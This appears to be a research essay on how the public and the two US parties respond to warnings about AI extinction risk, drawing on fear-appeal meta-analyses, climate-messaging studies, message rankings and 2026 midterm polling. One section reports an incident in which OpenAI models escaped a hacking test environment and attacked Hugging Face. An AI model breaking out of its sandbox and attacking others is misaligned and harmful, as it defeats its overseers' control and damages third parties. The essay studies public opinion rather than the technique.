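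Readers who disbelieve the warning would rate extinction less likely than the control group does, while readers who feel helpless accept the danger but conclude that they can do nothing about it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a common explanation, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who see a serious threat deal with the danger if they also see a workable response. Otherwise they deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing the threat down. Helplessness can therefore look like disbelief, so researchers need to ask people whether they think action would help.

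Distrust of the messenger is a particular problem for AI, because several of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Distrust may also vary by party. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some Republicans may now discount a warning about extinction from Anthropic's head because of that dispute.

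The table shows how each failure would look in an experiment, compared with a control group that saw no warning.

| Reaction | Perceived risk of extinction | Support for action | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentment | May not change | Falls | People say the message threatened their freedom |
| Disbelief | Falls | Probably falls | People call the message exaggerated |
| Helplessness | Rises, at least at first | Falls or stays the same | People say nothing they do would help |
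| Distrust | Depends on the speaker | Depends on the speaker | The same words work better from someone else |
| No effect | Same as control | Same as control | Narrow confidence intervals around zero |

The last row is the hardest to establish because it takes a large experiment. Experiments also tend to miss avoidance, because researchers pay participants to read the message, including people who would have skipped it at home.

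### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that three features of human psychology work against extinction messages. They take the risk seriously and want more public pressure for regulation, so they have no obvious reason to downplay it.

Trippenbach and colleagues' main argument is that people avoid thoughts of death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people relieve it by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They expect most people to notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

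According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to the views they already hold. If so, an extinction warning should make people who distrust technology distrust it more and make enthusiasts hold more firmly to their views, widening existing divisions. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than it once was. *Many Labs 4*, a project in which a group of laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment on the theory, could not reproduce the original result.

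Another argument concerns exponential growth, which people tend to underestimate. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who expects it to keep adding the same amount every six months will predict elevenfold growth. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. That is plausible for arguments about how soon the danger will arrive, but it matters much less for a message like the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which makes no claim about speed.

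Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the films that depict one make it look like fiction. The self-reference effect, which they cite here, is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The obvious counterexample is nuclear war, which frightened the public without having ended a civilisation. Their reply is that when the television film *The Day After* came out in 1983, people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the barrier could shrink as people gain experience of AI systems that misbehave. Incidents like the escaped OpenAI model in the Engagious focus groups may already be giving people some of that experience.

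Only the argument about death predicts backlash. Misjudging growth or lacking a personal connection would make a warning less persuasive, but neither would give people a reason to become less worried than before. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Extinction ranked last in their own message test, but the test had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction message backfired. They also cite the low number of internet searches for "AI extinction", which is evidence of indifference more than rejection.

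### Experiments on fear in health campaigns

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing the harm that will follow if they ignore it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, from experiments on subjects such as smoking, safe driving and cancer. In each, one group saw a frightening message and the other saw a milder one, a neutral one or nothing. The paper reports the effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour as *d*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive *d* means people moved in the direction the message recommended.

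| Experiments | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message said people could act, or that acting would work | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message did not say so | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| General population | 45 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Message mentioned death, effect measured the same day | 70 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
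| Message did not mention death, effect measured the same day | 124 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

On a yes/no question where 50% of people already agree, an effect of 0.29 would raise agreement to about 61%. The general-population effect of 0.14, a typical effect for a political message, would raise it to about 56%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that they could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That is a claim about averages for types of message, and individual messages could still have done harm. The results differed by far more than chance can explain, and their spread implies that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.45. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average, then:

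Share of messages with a negative true effect = Φ(−0.29 / 0.45) ≈ 26%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The estimate is rough, and some of the spread may come from differences in how researchers measured outcomes. But fear appeals could work on average even if a sizeable minority of them make things worse.

The results for messages that mentioned death partly support Trippenbach and colleagues. These messages had about half the immediate effect of those that did not mention death, although the two confidence intervals just overlap. In experiments that waited more than two weeks, they averaged an effect of 0.35, so the weakness did not seem to last. The only negative average in the main analysis, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its confidence interval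 runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero. Adding more fear made little difference. In the 21 samples that compared a moderately frightening message with a very frightening one, the difference was −0.05, with a wide margin of error.

A warning's advice about solutions seems to matter more. Messages that told people they could do something useful had twice the effect of messages that did not, though even messages without that advice did not backfire on average. Such advice is harder to give in extinction warnings, because an individual cannot stop a company from training a model the way they can stop smoking. A campaigner can still name a law and say how to support it.

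These figures may not apply to AI, for three reasons. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of about 23. Most of the messages asked people to change their own behaviour, so political party was rarely relevant. Most of the experiments did not describe who the message came from, so Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test the effect of distrusting the messenger.

Experiments on vaccination suggest that fear changes people's attitudes more readily than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

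Frightening messages can also make people fear the wrong thing. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues as evidence that such messages are sometimes counterproductive. Parents who saw pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent became more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. Similarly, a warning about how powerful AI could become might make some people keener for their own country to build it first.

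### Dire messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, because the danger is collective, the remedies are political and the parties disagree about it. The best-known evidence of backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), which argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, and that people protect this belief by doubting the warning.

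*Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive* (Jarrett, 2011) describes two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates read an article on global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible technological solutions. The apocalyptic ending made students who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical about global warming. The hopeful ending reduced scepticism whatever the students' beliefs. The second experiment used sentence puzzles to strengthen some participants' belief in a just world, then showed everyone a one-minute video in which a train speeds towards a child. Those who had solved the just-world puzzles were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to change their own behaviour.

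Both experiments were small for testing such a subtle claim. If half the 97 students in the first were strong believers in a just world, it could reliably detect a difference between the two halves' reactions only if that difference exceeded about 1.1 standard deviations, almost four times the average effect of a fear appeal. The second had 45 participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. All of them watched the video, so the experiment compared two states of mind, not a warning with no warning. Feinberg and Willer later joined a replication project, and Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, described the original studies as underpowered.

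A frightening message can also stop working without backfiring. In 2018, Skurka and colleagues reported that a threatening climate message made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. They found neither effect, and no average shift in the opposite direction.

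Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to one of 11 short exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message made up of alarming facts from real news and media sources. Its effect depended on what the researchers measured:

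- It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message did.
- It reduced the number of real trees that people earned by doing a tedious task on screen.
- It lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a 100-point scale.

The fall in tree planting may reflect helplessness, but people may also have run out of patience, because the messages that reduced planting took the longest to get through. The fall in policy support is better evidence of backlash. It affected a minority, since average belief was about 86, and the researchers had not asked people what they believed beforehand, so they estimated it with a statistical model.

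Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, split most of the same data by ideology, counting the more conservative half of each country's sample as conservatives and the other half as liberals. The doom message reduced conservatives' support for climate policy. In the control group, liberals scored about 3.4 points higher than conservatives on a 100-point scale of policy support, and the doom message significantly widened that gap, by 1.7 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.3).

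This result comes closest to the feared pattern, in which a frightening message causes backlash on one side only, but the effect is tiny and might be due to chance. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues made the same comparison for all 11 messages, so even if no message had affected the two sides differently, there would have been a roughly 40% chance that at least one comparison would look significant. They found no such difference for belief in climate change. Eight of the 11 messages reduced conservatives' tree planting, including an upbeat one about successful collective action, so the drop was not specific to fear.

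Strong language doesn't always divide people. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. Adding the crisis wording made the message neither more nor less effective. Both messages worked better on people with right-leaning views, who had more misperceptions to correct.

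### Whether people dig in when contradicted

Much of the worry about backlash comes from research on political facts. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. This finding, which became known as the backfire effect, encouraged the idea that contradicting partisans makes them more stubborn.

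Later researchers have struggled to replicate the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, deliberately including polarized subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that reliably pushed people further from the facts. Guess and Coppock looked for backlash against evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found none.

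These results are evidence against a general rule that Republicans who doubt AI risk become more doubtful when someone argues with them. They are less useful for judging the effects of fear or helplessness, because correcting an employment figure isn't frightening and doesn't ask readers to accept that everyone they know might die.

### Backlash against AI warnings

In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Bingaman and colleagues, warnings about extinction made people slightly more concerned on average or had no clear effect. The Harvard event offers only weak evidence about people who start out sceptical, since everyone there had chosen to attend. Kestin and Soares found that an attendee's initial estimate of the risk did not predict whether it would change, so those who began with low estimates do not seem to have become more sceptical.

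The published results of those three studies do not compare Republicans' reactions with Democrats', so they cannot show whether the warnings caused a backlash in one party. Conservatives' concern stayed nearly flat in YouGov's polls, which fits weak persuasion better than backlash, unless something else cancelled out a reaction against the warnings. Experiments of this size could still have missed a modest backlash.

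The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of the speaker. The experiments on extinction warnings varied the text or the pictures but never the speaker, so they cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats would react alike to the same sentence from a company head, a scientist or a senator. If a backlash exists in only one party, varying the speaker is probably the way to find it, since Republicans and Democrats trust different people.

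## Extinction, jobs or children: which messages move people to act

Even a warning that persuades both parties may have little political effect if few people treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

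About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two priorities. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else who ranked AI that high. These figures are rough because the 2% is rounded and could be anything from 1% to 3%. Still, people who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to make it a priority, and most voters who did make it a priority had some other reason.

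"Don't care" is too strong, because each voter could name only two issues and may care a good deal about a third. Some of the 27% may also mean something weaker than usual by "likely", as the answers to YouGov's question about alien invasions suggested.

Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience. Salience affects policy because politicians respond to votes they could lose. Suppose 80% of voters want an AI safety law and 20% oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents would change their vote over the law, a politician risks losing 0.8% of the electorate by blocking it and 2% by passing it. The law can therefore fail even with 80% support.

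In a related argument about lobbying, Trippenbach and colleagues write that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome. They expected this to favour the AI industry under the Trump administration, and pointed to the cryptocurrency industry, whose political spending had already brought results.

### What the midterms showed

AI was a minor reason for most people's votes in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. That figure covers every kind of worry about AI, so very few people can have voted mainly out of fear of extinction.

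*The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports findings similar to Cygnal's from a survey of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Inflation and the cost of living motivated the most people, but health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also motivated voters.

Exit polls seem to conflict with Cygnal's 1%. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call any number of issues a major factor, while Cygnal's figure appears to count only people's main reason. Data centres are also a narrower subject than AI, and people can object to one nearby because of their electricity bill.

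Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that voters preferred the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Such opinions matter most when people vote on them directly, because voters then don't have to choose between AI and the cost of living. Mills reports that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

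Candidates mostly attached AI to issues that voters already cared about. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertising about holding technology companies to account. The most common theme linked those companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, although some candidates warned of AI's dangers or promised to protect children. Just before the election, Tech Oversight suggested that Democrats may have found a winning message. That suggestion should be treated with some caution, because the group campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. That is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, since very few votes can decide a close race,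 but nobody has measured how many votes the issue moved.

Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested a year earlier why AI might work this way. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The researchers concluded that people see AI as one of many changes making life more pressured and less stable. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, described something similar to Mills. The voters he heard had no single complaint about AI, but were angry that the world seemed to be speeding up and moving out of their control.

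### How to rank 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The researchers had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

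Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It avoids a problem with rating scales, where many people give every message a high mark. Each respondent saw 60 messages over the 15 rounds, counting repeats, so each message came up about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its losses from its wins:

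Score = (times chosen most compelling − times chosen least compelling) ÷ times shown

The figures below are invented. They suppose that people saw the same four messages together 400 times.

| Message | Times shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 160 | 40 | +0.30 |
| Children | 400 | 120 | 80 | +0.10 |
| Weapons | 400 | 70 | 110 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 400 | 50 | 170 | −0.30 |

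The jobs message scores (160 − 40) ÷ 400 = 0.30. Scores range from −1, for a message that people picked as worst every time, to 1, for one they picked as best every time. The four scores add up to zero because every round has one winner and one loser. Trippenbach and colleagues also interpret a score of zero to mean that people chose the message as best and worst about equally often.

### Jobs first, extinction last

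In the real survey, messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. All three messages about children did well, and they varied less than the messages in any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

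Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups. But in their detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Responses to other themes varied more between groups. Weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Women responded more strongly than men to messages about children, which were also the second favourite theme among childless people.

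The weapons result may be the most interesting for campaigners worried about polarization. A warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon concerns mass death, as extinction messages do, but it has human villains and a familiar remedy in national security. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, Republicans were also more supportive than Democrats of testing AI for national-security reasons. A campaign about weapons could therefore widen the gap between the parties if it persuades Republicans more than Democrats. The ranking doesn't show whether this would happen. A theme that ranks high among Trump voters might persuade Harris voters just as well but rank lower among them because they like other themes even more.

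### Compelling compared with what

The same problem applies to the ranking as a whole, because some message must come last even if all of them work well. Suppose that 8%, 7%, 6% and 5% of people signed a petition after seeing messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and that 2% would have signed without a message. The extinction message would rank last, although it more than doubled the number of signatures. The jobs message could still rank first if no message made anyone sign. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a group that saw no message, so they cannot tell these situations apart.

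An average score also hides disagreement. A message that 40% of people pick as best and 40% pick as worst scores zero, and so does a message that nobody picks either way. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would be much better off with the first message. This matters especially for the extinction warning, which has clearly recruited some people who gave up careers for the cause.

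The mental health average was low mainly because people disliked one message, a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two messages averaged zero. Because each theme had only three messages, poor wording may also have lowered the extinction messages' scores, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

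The greatest weakness of Trippenbach and colleagues' survey is that it asked people to predict which messages would make them act, and people are poor judges of their own future behaviour. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A theme could therefore rank highest and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action. Messages about children may be better at prompting political action, because parents already expect governments to protect children from dangerous products.

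Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their survey tested the strategy they recommend, which is to mobilise people around everyday harms and then press for laws that also cover catastrophe. They wrote all 18 messages. The result may still be right, but a group that believed in warning about extinction would probably have written three stronger extinction messages.

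None of the three studies in this section measured real action, so a field experiment would be far more convincing. A campaign could randomly send supporters an email about extinction, jobs or children, or one with only a plain request, and count how many people in each group contacted their representative. If 2% did so after the plain request and 3% after the extinction email, the campaign would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a one-point difference between the parties in the email's effect would take about four times as many people. A large campaign sends that many emails in a morning.

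### Experiments about bias

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to explain social issues, did compare its messages with no message. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, but the institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, and ChatGPT came out during that period.

The 32 messages dealt with what AI is and how it can repeat society's prejudices, for instance when police use it to send patrols to neighbourhoods with many past arrests. None was about extinction. The institute recommends that campaigners define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, stress that people are involved at every stage, and present AI's harms as a matter of power and justice.

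The messages changed answers by about 2% to 7%. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose 1.75% when a message compared AI to an "echo" of society's biases, a change too small to distinguish from no effect. It rose 6.5% when the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Readers who learned that people design, test and interpret AI were about 4% to 6% less likely to think it could work without humans.

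These results call for caution for much the same reason as those of the Hoes and Gilardi experiments. The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages and wrote five sets of questions. If it compared every message with the control group on every set, it made 160 comparisons, and about eight would look significant by luck. The effects it cites to support its advice also concern beliefs about AI. Its surveys asked about support for new laws and whether a candidate's position on AI mattered to people's vote, but it cites no effect on either.

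The institute also does not report effects by party. Many of the messages mention harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", which would probably appeal more to Democrats than to Republicans. The institute tested each message on about 225 people, of whom about 90 were Republicans or leaned Republican. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, it could have reliably detected a difference between the parties only if the difference exceeded about 11 points on its 100-point scales. Campaigners who want to avoid polarizing the public therefore cannot assume that talking about bias is safer than talking about extinction.

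The FrameWorks Institute treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that distracts people from the harms of biased systems. In August 2023 it held six focus groups of six people each, in which some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious, and the conversation moved on to what people could do about it.

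Telling people that AI isn't conscious may well work as persuasion, but it addresses a different worry from the one in the extinction statement. A system does not need to be conscious to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or to be hard to stop. A chess program beats its opponent without feeling anything. People who stop worrying because of this message have been reassured more about the AI in films than about the argument for extinction risk, and they might start worrying again when they hear of an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

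### Company heads or a real incident

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, and many observers called the incident a "warning shot".

Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. Its focus groups were dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that they should take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

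This is the nearest thing to evidence on how the speaker affects the two sides, which the experiments on extinction warnings did not test. It is also a little surprising, since by 2026 Democrats distrusted AI companies more than Republicans did. Liberals may have reasoned that a company head who calls his own product dangerous is speaking against his interest. Conservatives may have suspected hype, or an attempt to bring in regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Engagious does not report the reasons, and with only a few small groups, the difference could be due to chance.

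For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Conservatives, who had resisted the company heads' warnings, now also found catastrophe plausible.

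The incident was not the only thing that changed between the rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face attack |
| AI's effect on people | It is "making people dumber" | It is "dehumanizing" |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

Any of these changes could have helped. "Dehumanizing" scored much better than the complaint it replaced, by a slightly wider margin among liberals, and listeners who agree with one point may be more willing to accept the next. Admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood may have disarmed people who were about to say so themselves. Participants then cited *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the script may have given them that familiar reference point. The simplest alternative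 explanation is that the three company heads put conservatives off, so any script without them would have done better.

Four scripts would be enough to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the incident: one with the company heads, one with the attack, one with both and one with neither. The firm would keep everything else the same and assign people to scripts at random. With a few hundred conservatives and a few hundred liberals per script, the test would also show whether the attack narrows the gap between them or only makes both groups more worried.

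People may not need to fear catastrophe to support AI policies. In the first round of sessions, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, an emergency off switch and stronger controls on exports of AI chips. Conservatives were reluctant to support "more regulation" but more willing to accept specific rules. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is more support than polls on cooperation would suggest.

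If people already support the rules, a warning about catastrophe cannot add much support. It could still make them care more, and so bring them closer to voting or writing to Congress over AI, but Engagious reports no measure of that.

### Whether incidents change minds outside the room

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the power of real cases to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The heuristic can mislead, because one vivid case is weak evidence of how often such cases happen. But the Hugging Face attack does show that current models can break out of a test, which many people had reason to doubt.

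According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low even then. The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and linked it to a chatbot. His death apparently led more people to look up regulation than years of warnings about extinction had. But searches follow news coverage, and curiosity can pass within days.

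Jain and a colleague at The Argument also expect opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022. There is a hint of this in The Argument's poll, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

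So far there is little sign that the Hugging Face attack moved conservatives nationally. In figures YouGov published two months after the attack, conservatives were no more concerned about AI ending humanity than in 2023. If the attack had affected conservatives everywhere as it seems to have affected those in Engagious's focus groups, their concern should have risen, unless that concern had fallen beforehand. Most likely many of them had not heard about the attack. The focus group participants learned the details from a script written to be easy to follow, and gave their reactions within minutes.

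The comparison with abortion is also limited, because the Supreme Court's ruling changed the law for millions of women, who could see what it meant for them, while the Hugging Face attack did hardly any harm outside two companies. Incidents of that size may well change beliefs about AI long before they affect how people vote.

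## What happens when party leaders take sides

A president's opinion reaches far more people than an incident or an advert does, and it shows supporters which view belongs to their side. On 13 September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow down AI that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had made or endorsed the day before. If Republicans take their view of AI from their leader, they should have become less worried in the following weeks. Polls from late September and October show a wide gap between the parties, but part of that gap already existed in July, and most Republicans still wanted caution.

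### How a shared worry becomes a party issue

Most people hold loose opinions on a new issue, and those opinions have little to do with party. When a leading politician takes a firm position and a rival takes the opposite one, reporters cover the dispute as a contest between parties. Supporters who follow the news learn where their side stands, and some of them adopt its view. It then becomes harder for politicians to disagree with their party, because they have to face supporters who have adopted its position.

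Supporters have a sensible reason to follow their party's leaders. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party signals as a shortcut that spares people from judging a hard question themselves. The risk of extinction from AI is among the hardest political questions to judge, and specialists disagree about it. A voter who has agreed with a party for twenty years could reasonably adopt its opinion. But the shortcut fails when leaders hold a view for reasons unrelated to the facts, and voters may not check whether they do.

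It is hard to show that people follow their leaders, because the two usually agree already. A Republican who opposes a higher minimum wage may have learned that view from the party or joined the party because of it. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, political scientists at Brigham Young University, got around this problem by focusing on Trump, who had taken both sides of several issues while running for president.

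BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes their experiment. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans about subjects including abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, and randomly divided them into three groups. The control group gave its opinions without reading about Trump's positions. The second group first read that Trump had taken the liberal side of each issue, such as supporting a minimum wage above $10 an hour. The third group first read that he had taken the conservative side.

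Many people moved towards whichever position they had read that Trump held. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics were the most likely to move. Conservatives moved even when Trump's position was the liberal one, so they can't simply have been agreeing with a view they already held.

These were old issues on which most Americans had had years to form opinions. The weak correlation between people's two answers about data centres suggests that views about AI are less settled, so a party cue might move them further. But Barber and Pope put Trump's position in the question itself, and the effect may be smaller outside a survey, where many people never hear what the president thinks about a subject.

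### How climate change became a party issue

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. To find out why, Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used software to analyse news coverage over the same period, including signals from each party's politicians.

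Big Think reports that Merkley and Stecula found that changes in politicians' statements came before changes in public opinion, and that changes in opinion did not predict later statements. If politicians were merely echoing their voters, scepticism should have risen first.

More surprisingly, cues from Democrats best predicted Republican scepticism. ZME Science (2020) quotes the researchers as calling Democratic cues the "most consistent factor" behind the pattern. Republicans seem to have moved away from the cause after noticing that their opponents had taken it up. Political scientists call this an out-group cue, a signal that pushes people away because of who sends it.

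A quarterly series from 2001 to 2014 has only 56 points, and other things happened in those years, including a deep recession. One change can also come before another without causing it. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the cues made some of them more sceptical. The experiment showed only an immediate effect among volunteers, but its weaknesses differ from those of the polls, and their results agree.

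This is consistent with the studies in which arguments persuaded both parties, because people in those studies read evidence about a policy, while here they learned that an opponent supported it. The same sentence about extinction could persuade Republicans in an anonymous headline but put them off when a Democratic leader repeats it.

Leaders don't have this power over every belief. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. The amount of news conservatives consumed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Presumably people's views on evolution come from religion and upbringing, so politicians have little influence on them. Hardly anyone grew up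 with a view on whether AI could end humanity, so AI looks more like climate change in this respect.

Tesler found that political leaders most influence people who follow the news, while Barber and Pope found that they most influence people who know little about politics. Both can be true, because a leader's cue has to reach people before it can change their minds. Barber and Pope delivered the cue to everyone, so the people with the weakest opinions moved most. In ordinary life, people with weak opinions often miss the news.

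### Divisions older than the dispute

The public may divide over AI even without party leaders taking sides, since people can also base their views on what they already believe about business and jobs. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, with two colleagues, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect prices, product quality and work, particularly whether it would replace workers or help them. Their article appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* before the September dispute.

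The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Someone who expects lower prices, better products and more help at work would probably be in one group, and someone who expects the opposite on all three in another. The method does not use party, age or income to form the groups, so the researchers can check afterwards whether the groups differ politically.

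Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and colleagues found four groups of people with different expectations of AI. Some expected it to benefit the economy broadly, while a significant share thought it would harm consumers and replace workers. People who saw a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on certain systems. Optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already followed party lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit them.

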